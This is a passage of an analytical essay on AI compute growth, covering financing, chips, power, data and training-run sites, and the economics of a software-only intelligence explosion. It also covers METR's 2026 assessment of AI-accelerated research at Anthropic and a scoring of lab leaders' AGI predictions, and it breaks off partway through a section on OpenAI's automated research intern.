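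The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that investors wait for profits from earlier spending before they fund more. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for this infrastructure, and lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. They pay out the money for the chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so that they always hold collateral, but the next stage doesn't depend on profits from the last.

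A long lead time delays deliveries, but it doesn't slow their growth if the lab orders early enough. A company that wants to quadruple its compute each year and faces a three-year wait can order three years ahead, though it then has to guess its revenue that far ahead too.

Anthropic has made a very large guess of this kind. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus showed $542 billion to $567 billion of commitments for compute and infrastructure, including $417 billion for deals starting in 2026 or 2027 and lasting up to 20 years. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) gives more than $895 billion from an amended filing a week later, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. The totals differ because they count different things. Both cover payments spread over many years, so neither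 describes a trillion-dollar cluster.

Even these sums wouldn't cover growth at the recent pace through 2030. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If that rate kept growing fourfold a year, the company would spend $448 billion in about two years. Spread evenly to the end of 2030, the same money would pay for about 2.7 times the third-quarter rate.

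### Renting the rest of the world's chips

A lab could add compute quickly by renting chips that other companies already have running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the total is still under half with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. The rest served cloud customers, smaller AI developers, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI.

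It seems that a lab could rent much more compute, but not ten times more. The world had the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s in operation, depending on how long installation takes. If OpenAI had rented all of them, it would have had only 7 to 9 times its own 1.74 million. xAI had about 615,000, so a tenfold increase would have taken 38% to 51% of the world's supply.

Actual leases have been much smaller. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 gave it only about 25% more compute than it had in December 2025. Anthropic would have needed about 36 sites of that size to reach ten times its December total.

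Most of the supply also belongs to competitors. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could put their own needs first. Its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and rivals.

The leading labs are gradually taking a larger share of the world's compute, which leaves them less room to expand. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute and grow fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in the world total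 settles at that rate, the two labs would reach 80% in about three years instead.

After that, a lab's compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry's output, unless the lab takes a larger share of the chips from other labs. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 30 months, compared with 20 months at fourfold growth. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

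AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected a similar schedule. It put the world's total at the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027, with each of the two or three largest AI companies using 15% to 20%. That would give a leading lab 15 to 20 million, about ten times what OpenAI had two years earlier. The increase would be gradual, and several labs would get it at about the same time.

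### Chips and power

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the parts, rather than making the processor itself. Supply can still jump, however. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is more in one quarter than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025, though several companies want those chips. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

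OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity in December 2025, so ten times as many chips of the same kind would need 19 gigawatts. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. Newer chips reduce the power needed because they do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the power capacity of the largest site doubles every ten months and its computing capacity every seven. At those rates, a tenfold increase in computing capacity takes 23 months and about five times as much power.

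Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. The local grid couldn't supply the 280 megawatts that Colossus 1 drew in 2025, so SpaceX avoided this wait by using mobile generators. Labs can also avoid part of the wait by using sites that already have a grid connection. Anthropic is using five such sites for its $50 billion project, from several developers who can build at the same time.

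### Money

Anthropic's deals suggest a price of roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for a little over one gigawatt of TPU systems and $15.2 billion for data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. At that price, the 17 gigawatts OpenAI would have needed for a tenfold increase would have cost about $770 billion. This estimate is high because newer chips would need less power, but it is close to the total OpenAI had contracted by September 2026, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts at $750 billion, to be paid over years.

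Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its evidence comes from one company with strong backers. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the debt for the chips, and the lenders asked for 5.75% interest on most of it. Investors in the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't guarantee asked for 8.5%, partly because they are repaid last. Lenders would probably want better terms for a project 15 times as large, and the big cloud companies have less cash to spare for guarantees. Epoch AI projected that these companies' combined investment would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

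Revenue has supported the spending so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. That would pay for about three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, but less than a year and a half if spending keeps growing fourfold. Anthropic's customers pay mainly for what they use, and much of that revenue is not under long-term contract. If demand fell, the company would still owe for its compute.

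### Data and distance

The need for training data is harder to estimate because labs say little about what they train on. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough estimate. If a lab divides a tenfold increase in compute equally between a larger model and more text, each grows by √10, or about 3.2 times. A run that used 20 trillion tokens would then need 63 trillion. A lab without enough text could generate artificial text or make the model larger still, with less benefit from each operation. Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of good problems instead of more text.

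The chips may also be spread across sites that are each too small for the run. In December 2025 the world's largest data center, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s. The 870,000-chip run in the OpenAI example would not have fit there or in any of the smaller sites OpenAI used.

Single sites have since grown large enough for a big step. If a lab used all 1.1 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2 for 90 days, at 35% of their maximum speed, it would perform:

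1.1×10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 = 3×10^27 FLOP

That is six times the estimate for Grok 4. The same calculation for Hyperion in January 2028 gives 10^28 FLOP, or 20 times Grok 4. But if training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year from Grok 4's release, the largest run by that date would be 32 to 56 times the size of Grok 4's. To stay on that trend, labs will have to train for longer or spread a run over several sites.

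Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* suggested in 2025 that labs might link distant sites because it is hard to bring enough power to one place. Pretraining is hard to divide this way because the chips have to stay synchronized, and a slow connection holds up the whole run. Reinforcement learning should be easier to divide, since much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which separate sites can do independently before sending back the results.

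### How long a lead would last

Suppose two labs start with equal compute, and one grows tenfold in a year while the other stays on the trend of 4 to 5 times a year. The slower lab reaches the same level 5 to 8 months later. It may catch up sooner if it sees the expansion coming, which it probably will, because a large data center takes a year or more to build and the construction is visible. Epoch AI alone uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

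Rivals respond quickly when one company builds the largest site. Colossus 1 was the largest for nearly ten months from September 2024. Between June 2025 and May 2026, the record changed hands six times among sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and nobody kept it for as long as four months. Rivals can match a reallocation of existing chips even faster, because they have their own chips to reallocate. Even developers with much less compute follow closely. The best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

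Diverting chips from serving customers is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue between August and December 2025, using about $4 billion of inference compute. In the proportional reallocation, OpenAI gives up 47% of its serving capacity. If revenue fell by the same percentage, OpenAI would lose $2.8 billion over five months. It could lose less by restricting free users first.

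Anthropic would lose more revenue for each chip it moved from serving customers to research. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. One estimate for the first half of the year is that less than a third of its compute served customers. If that was also true in the second quarter, each dollar of serving compute brought in more than $6. The true figure is somewhat lower, because cloud companies run some of Anthropic's models on their own chips and share the revenue. Moving half of the serving compute to research would have raised research compute by less than 25%. The lost revenue could have reached $5.8 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute.

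At those prices it makes more sense to rent extra chips than to divert them from serving customers, if any are available to rent. Chips were scarce in 2026, and demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Customers turned away by one lab could go to a competitor, and their payments would help the competitor buy more chips. Lenders financed Anthropic's equipment against its future lease payments, so a lab that gave up much of its revenue for a training run would also have more trouble financing its next data center.

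## Would extra compute speed the step from human-level AI to superintelligence?

A compute lead of a few months may matter more once AI can do AI research, because chips can then run AI researchers as well as experiments. Each improvement in algorithms lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. If research labor is the main limit on progress, this loop could take AI from human level to superintelligence without new hardware, which is called a software-only intelligence explosion. If experiments are the main limit, the AI researchers would mostly wait for results, and progress would depend on how fast compute grows.

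### A formula with two inputs

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much output comes from given inputs. A common version for AI software is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F^λ

F = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

A is software efficiency, K is experiment compute, L is research labor, and F is the research effort that compute and labor produce together. A 1% increase in experiment compute raises effort by ε%, and a 1% increase in labor raises it by (1 − ε)%. A λ below 1 means that parallel projects partly duplicate each other, so doubling effort less than doubles the rate of improvement. β again sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

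Suppose for a moment that experiments don't matter (ε = 0) and that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so F rises in proportion to A. Dividing the first equation by A gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, but slows down if λ is smaller, and the loop dies out. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or r, so an explosion requires r above 1.

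Experiments make the condition harder to meet because, when the number of chips is fixed, only the labor part of F grows. The condition then becomes (1 − ε) × r > 1.

### Estimates of the returns

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways. One measured research input by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but very uncertain.

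The other used OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Software efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1 a year in natural logarithms, or about threefold. Compute spending grew at 1.3 (3.7-fold) and staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). For ε they took compute's share of research spending, about 0.67, which is correct if markets are competitive. The result is:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

That is almost exactly at the threshold. With a fixed number of chips, it falls to 0.33 × 0.96, or 0.32. If λ is 1, each doubling of software efficiency would then take about 1.6 times as long as the one before. The same adjustment divides the paper-based estimates by three, putting them below 1 as well.

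The exact compute share doesn't change this much. Ho and Whitfill guessed that it was between 0.59 and 0.75, which gives an adjusted figure of 0.40 at one end and 0.23 at the other. The other inputs to the estimate are less reliable. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly. Counting their research would lower the growth of research effort and raise r. The paper counts have a similar gap, since language models borrowed residual connections, a standard part of their design, from computer vision. Output is measured only by an average growth rate, although reasoning models may have sped up progress partway through.

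The formula may be wrong for this purpose. Economists developed it for whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year, while in an intelligence explosion they would grow by orders of magnitude. It also includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence, and unlimited copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. Ho and Whitfill concluded that more statistical analysis of old data would resolve little. They proposed experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find, or testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

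### Is there a speed limit?

In the formula above, more labor always helps a little. A stricter view is that progress has a ceiling unless compute grows too. Economists express this with another production function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, α is the weight of compute, and ρ measures how well labor can replace compute. At ρ = 0 this becomes the earlier formula for F. When ρ is negative, there is a maximum speed that no amount of labor can exceed. With α at 0.5 and compute fixed, progress speeds up by these factors:

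| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that a software-only explosion would soon stall at that value. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, far less than it would with millions of AI researchers. He added that they measure the effect of having more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a lab were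 as good as its best one.

Davidson also found the low ceilings implausible. He doubted that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress only sixfold, since they could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failures early and optimize all the code. He thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute limits progress little at first, and seriously only after AI labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. He put the chance at 10% to 40% for an explosion, which he defined as effective compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

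He also argues that labs need experiments, not compute as such, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This is a good argument against a fixed ceiling, but it isn't a reason to raise Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.32. The compute needed per experiment was also falling between 2022 and 2025, so the growth they measured already includes that effect.

Skeptics answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that more efficient algorithms don't make more of these possible. Davidson responds that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's compute, yet algorithms kept improving. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labor can replace compute. They found that it does so easily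 in their baseline model, but hardly at all when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Their data on wages and research compute were limited, so the answer depends mostly on which model is right.

More recent theory leaves the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the conditions under which AI labor can replace human labor, and explicitly sets aside shortages of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labor, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. Training compute can be a bottleneck because a lab that discovers a better training method still has to train a new model before the AI systems doing its research become smarter.

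### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published evidence from inside a lab in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

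METR relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it did get their scores and the dates when most employees gained access. These data matter because the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio was 1.4 with models from all developers included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

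METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still couldn't by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

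Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details on bottlenecks. Outsiders can examine the AECI scores but not METR's reasons for the 80% figure.

Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, while the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These figures agree with METR's assessment but aren't independent of it, since they all come from Anthropic's data.

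### Other explanations for the acceleration

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. A one-time jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one, and the larger model would account for part of the year's gain.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more serious objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first part of this argument, finding strong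 evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently driven by reasoning models.

METR already allows for some of this, since it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025 and applies its 80% figure only to the present. A one-time change in training would put Anthropic's scores on a steeper straight line, while AI that speeds up research should make the line curve upward. But the public scores cover only one year and a handful of models, which is too little data to tell which is happening.

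### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI did double the pace, its effect on individual researchers must be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked this out from the public version of METR's report. She works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress in effective compute. She estimates 2 to 3 times as fast.
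2. Better algorithms take both labor and experiments. If the two count about equally, doubling the labor multiplies the pace by √2. An increase of 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, she thinks it may have to be about 10.

An uplift of 10 here means that each researcher does ten days' work every day. That is more useful than a team ten times as large, because people in a team have to coordinate and can't do every task in parallel.

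The first two steps are easy to test with METR's range of uncertainty. Suppose algorithms used to account for half of progress, measured in orders of magnitude. If the total doubles and the compute half stays the same, algorithms have to supply 1.5 where they used to supply 0.5, which is three times as much. Other values for the overall pace give:

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labor uplift needed at the start |
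|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

The values that METR would not find surprising therefore correspond to anything from a modest uplift to an enormous one. The required uplift also depends on labor's share of research effort. If that share is only a third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, tripling the pace requires an uplift of 27 instead of 9.

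The third step is even more sensitive. Under Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, with equal weights for labor and compute and a λ of 1, the uplift has to keep rising for algorithms to keep improving at 2.5 times the old rate. It starts at about 6 and must reach 14 after three months, 31 after six months and nearly 160 after a year. A current uplift of 10 fits these assumptions only if AI began causing the faster pace about two months ago. If AI has been causing it for longer, the difficulty of finding improvements must be growing more slowly than the formula assumes.

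Cotra notes that her figure is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally. Such reports are a weak check, because a gain in speed can overstate the gain in value. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. If Anthropic's 12 is a gain in speed and overstates value by the same proportion, the useful uplift is roughly 6 to 8. That would still be enough to explain an overall pace of 1.7 times, at least at first.

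Ryan Greenblatt thought even a fourfold productivity gain was very unlikely in April, when Anthropic's staff reported one. He wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if it were true.

### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. (If the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a log scale, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8 = 1.74.) This estimate put the actual speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

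They estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
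| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date partly because it includes the further speedup from AI doing more of the research. It also relies on an unusual set of simulations, since so few of the original ones reached that pace in time. Adding a requirement that the speedup be only 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the date later.

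All the authors now expect SAR in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

These methods agree fairly well, but most depend on Anthropic's data about itself. If the pace has really risen 1.4 times, or if reasoning training explains most of the change, several of the dates move later together. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He disagrees only mildly, and he had expected fast progress before the report. By his account, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

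We also can't infer from the dates what happens after SAR. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks full automation of AI research is much closer, but he is only moderately more confident that it will set off an intelligence explosion. In the feedback loop he describes, more capable models provide more research labor, which produces more research progress. The first link turned out much stronger than he expected, but the evidence for the second is less clear.

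If Anthropic's software progress has doubled or tripled without faster growth in compute, extra labor must help more than a little even without extra chips. In the table of speed limits, a ρ of −1 allows at most a doubling, so it no longer looks tenable. But ten times the labor speeds up progress 2.4 times at a ρ of −0.4 and 3.2 times at a ρ of 0, and METR's estimate is far too imprecise to distinguish between them. Davidson has always thought it more plausible that compute would become a bottleneck later on. He adds that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, so progress could slow if training runs stopped growing.

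By his estimate, automating AI research would make progress 2 to 3 times as fast even without an explosion.

### What a tenfold gain buys above human level

Forecasts of an explosion usually count progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay tries to say what each one is worth once AI matches top researchers. His guess is that a tenfold gain could provide all of the following at once:

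- 3 times as many copies running in parallel
- 1.25 times the speed
- about 1.2 standard deviations more ability, measured against people in the same profession

A lab could choose a different mix, for instance by training a smaller model that runs faster.

Standard deviations are easier to picture as ranks. In a profession of 2 million people, a person 2 standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th, and a person 4 standard deviations above ranks about 63rd. Five standard deviations is slightly above the best person in the field. Greenblatt supposes that AI starts 0.5 standard deviations below the best human AI researcher, or about 4.5 above the median. One tenfold gain takes it to 5.7. If ability follows a normal distribution, only about one in 80 professions of that size would contain someone that capable.

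Greenblatt's median guess is that a lab going as fast as possible would gain six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation. In his scenario, the lab starts with 20,000 AI copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human researcher, together doing the work of a million people. Six tenfold gains multiply the number of copies by 3^6, or about 700, and their speed by 1.25^6, or about 4. After rounding, he gets 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, doing the work of 4 billion people. Their ability rises by 7.2 standard deviations, to more than 6 standard deviations above the best human. His median exceeds the five orders of magnitude that define an explosion for Davidson, who gave such an explosion a 10% to 40% chance.

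The figure for ability comes from only a few comparisons. Besides the exam scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Greenblatt used OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each was about one standard deviation better than the last at competitive programming and mathematics. o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but that probably counts only reinforcement learning. If total training compute rose by less than that, a tenfold increase in the total would raise ability by more than one standard deviation.

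Other comparisons give larger numbers. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. However, a program can generate its own practice games in Go because the game has exact rules and a clear winner, and research has neither to the same degree. Greenblatt calls the whole exercise speculative.

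A bigger problem is that most of the evidence comes from within the human range of ability. The best researchers at a lab are much more productive than the typical ones, which suggests that extra ability still raises productivity at the top of that range. Nobody knows if this continues at 6 standard deviations beyond the best person. An AI that good might choose far better experiments, or its extra ability might add little because it would still have to wait for the results.

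### What a lab with more chips gains

The amount of hardware a lab already has would matter a great deal, even in an intelligence explosion that needs no new hardware. In today's labs, ten times more experiment compute raises research effort less than tenfold because the staff stays the same size. The increase is a factor of 10^ε, where ε is the weight given to compute. That factor is 2.8 with Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 and 4.7 with Ho and Whitfill's 0.67. Once AI does all the research, ten times more chips can run ten times as many experiments and ten times as many AI researchers, so research effort rises tenfold whatever the value of ε.

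With Ho and Whitfill's estimates, a lab that keeps a tenfold lead and shares nothing eventually has software better by these factors:

with human researchers: 10^(0.67 × 0.96) = 4.4

with AI researchers: 10^(1 / (1/0.96 − 0.33)) = 25

If a developer also uses ten times more training compute, its advantage in effective compute rises to 44-fold with human researchers and 250-fold with AI researchers. At the industry's earlier pace of 15-fold a year, those advantages equal 17 and 24 months of progress. The advantage builds up gradually, and leaks or copying would reduce it.

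These figures assume that progress slows without new chips. If returns are high enough for an explosion, the advantage has no fixed size, but the larger lab still moves faster. With a λ of 1 and ten times the chips, it makes the same software improvements in a tenth of the time. If parallel work overlaps a lot and λ is 0.5, it takes about a third of the time. With that λ, if an explosion would take the smaller lab a year, the larger one could finish in about four months, so it could automate its research nearly eight months later and still reach superintelligence first.

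The time that training runs take limits this advantage. More chips can shorten a run or allow several at once, but the lab still has to finish one generation of AI researchers before that generation can design the next. If each generation takes three months to train and test, and reaching superintelligence takes four generations, the process takes a year no matter how many experiments the lab can run in between.

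A faster pace also changes the value of a compute lead. If everyone moves twice as fast, the 10 months gained from ten times more training compute shrink to 5, though each month represents a larger difference in ability.

A data center ordered after AI research is automated would open too late to affect an intelligence explosion that lasts a few months. The lab would have to use the chips it already has or could rent. It could also move chips from serving customers to research, but for a company like OpenAI, which used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers, that would at most double the compute available for research.

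## When have the leading labs said AGI would arrive, and what happened?

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all given dates for human-level AI, and some of those dates have passed. In the tables below, a claim is "met" if the event happened on time, "late" if it happened after the date, and "missed" if the date passed and the event still hasn't happened. Claims with dates after early December 2026 are "open". Some claims are too vague to score, usually because the speaker didn't specify a test.

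By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded 5 of the 11 predictions it tracked. It counted one as correct, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. This 20% hit rate is weak evidence about the labs in general, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and has no category for predicted events that happen late.

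### OpenAI's dates

Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. He gave no definition and no probability. Counting from September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. Ten times more training compute might save roughly 10 months, which is small compared with that range. Compute was still central to his reasoning, because he argued that deep learning gets predictably better with scale and that developers would keep putting more resources into it. That autumn he also told Reddit users that OpenAI believed AGI was achievable with current hardware.

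In January 2025, Altman wrote in his blog post "Reflections" that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The company defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", according to VentureBeat (2025). The post gave no date, but Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Two weeks later, as rumors spread that OpenAI already had AGI, he asked fans to lower their expectations, Fortune (2025) reported.

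In the same post, Altman made a prediction that is easier to check. He believed that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as missed, but "late" seems fairer. The best evidence comes from OpenAI. At the start of 2026, its median researcher by agent use still used coding agents only modestly, and agents' total running time in the research organization didn't exceed human working time until about June. If agents had changed what companies produced in 2025, an AI lab should have been among the first to see it.

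Altman did better in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights. At OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026, research lead Tejal Patwardhan said the company's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematics problems that had been open for decades (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

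| Said | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI could exceed experts in most fields within ten years | Open |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | Too vague |
| January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Late |
| January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive by January 2029 | Open |
| June 2025 | Systems that find novel insights are likely in 2026 | Met |
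| June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027 | Open |
| September 2025 | It would be very surprising not to have models that do things people can't by 2030 | Too vague |
| October 2025 | Automated research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| October 2025 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Open |
| 2026 | More of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside by the end of 2028 | Too vague |
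| August 2026 | OpenAI will have an internal system that Altman would call AGI by the end of 2026 | Open |

The May 2023 claim comes from an OpenAI post on governing superintelligence. The others come from Altman, who was joined in October 2025 by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The September 2025 claim is too vague because chess programs already do things that people can't. It comes from an interview with the German newspaper *Die Welt*, which Fortune (2025) quoted. The claim about data centers, reported in Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*, has no unit of measurement.

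### The automated research intern

The two October 2025 goals are the most specific OpenAI has published. In a livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). The Information attributed the same dates to Pachocki. Altman added on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips labs use for AI, and that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach the goal.

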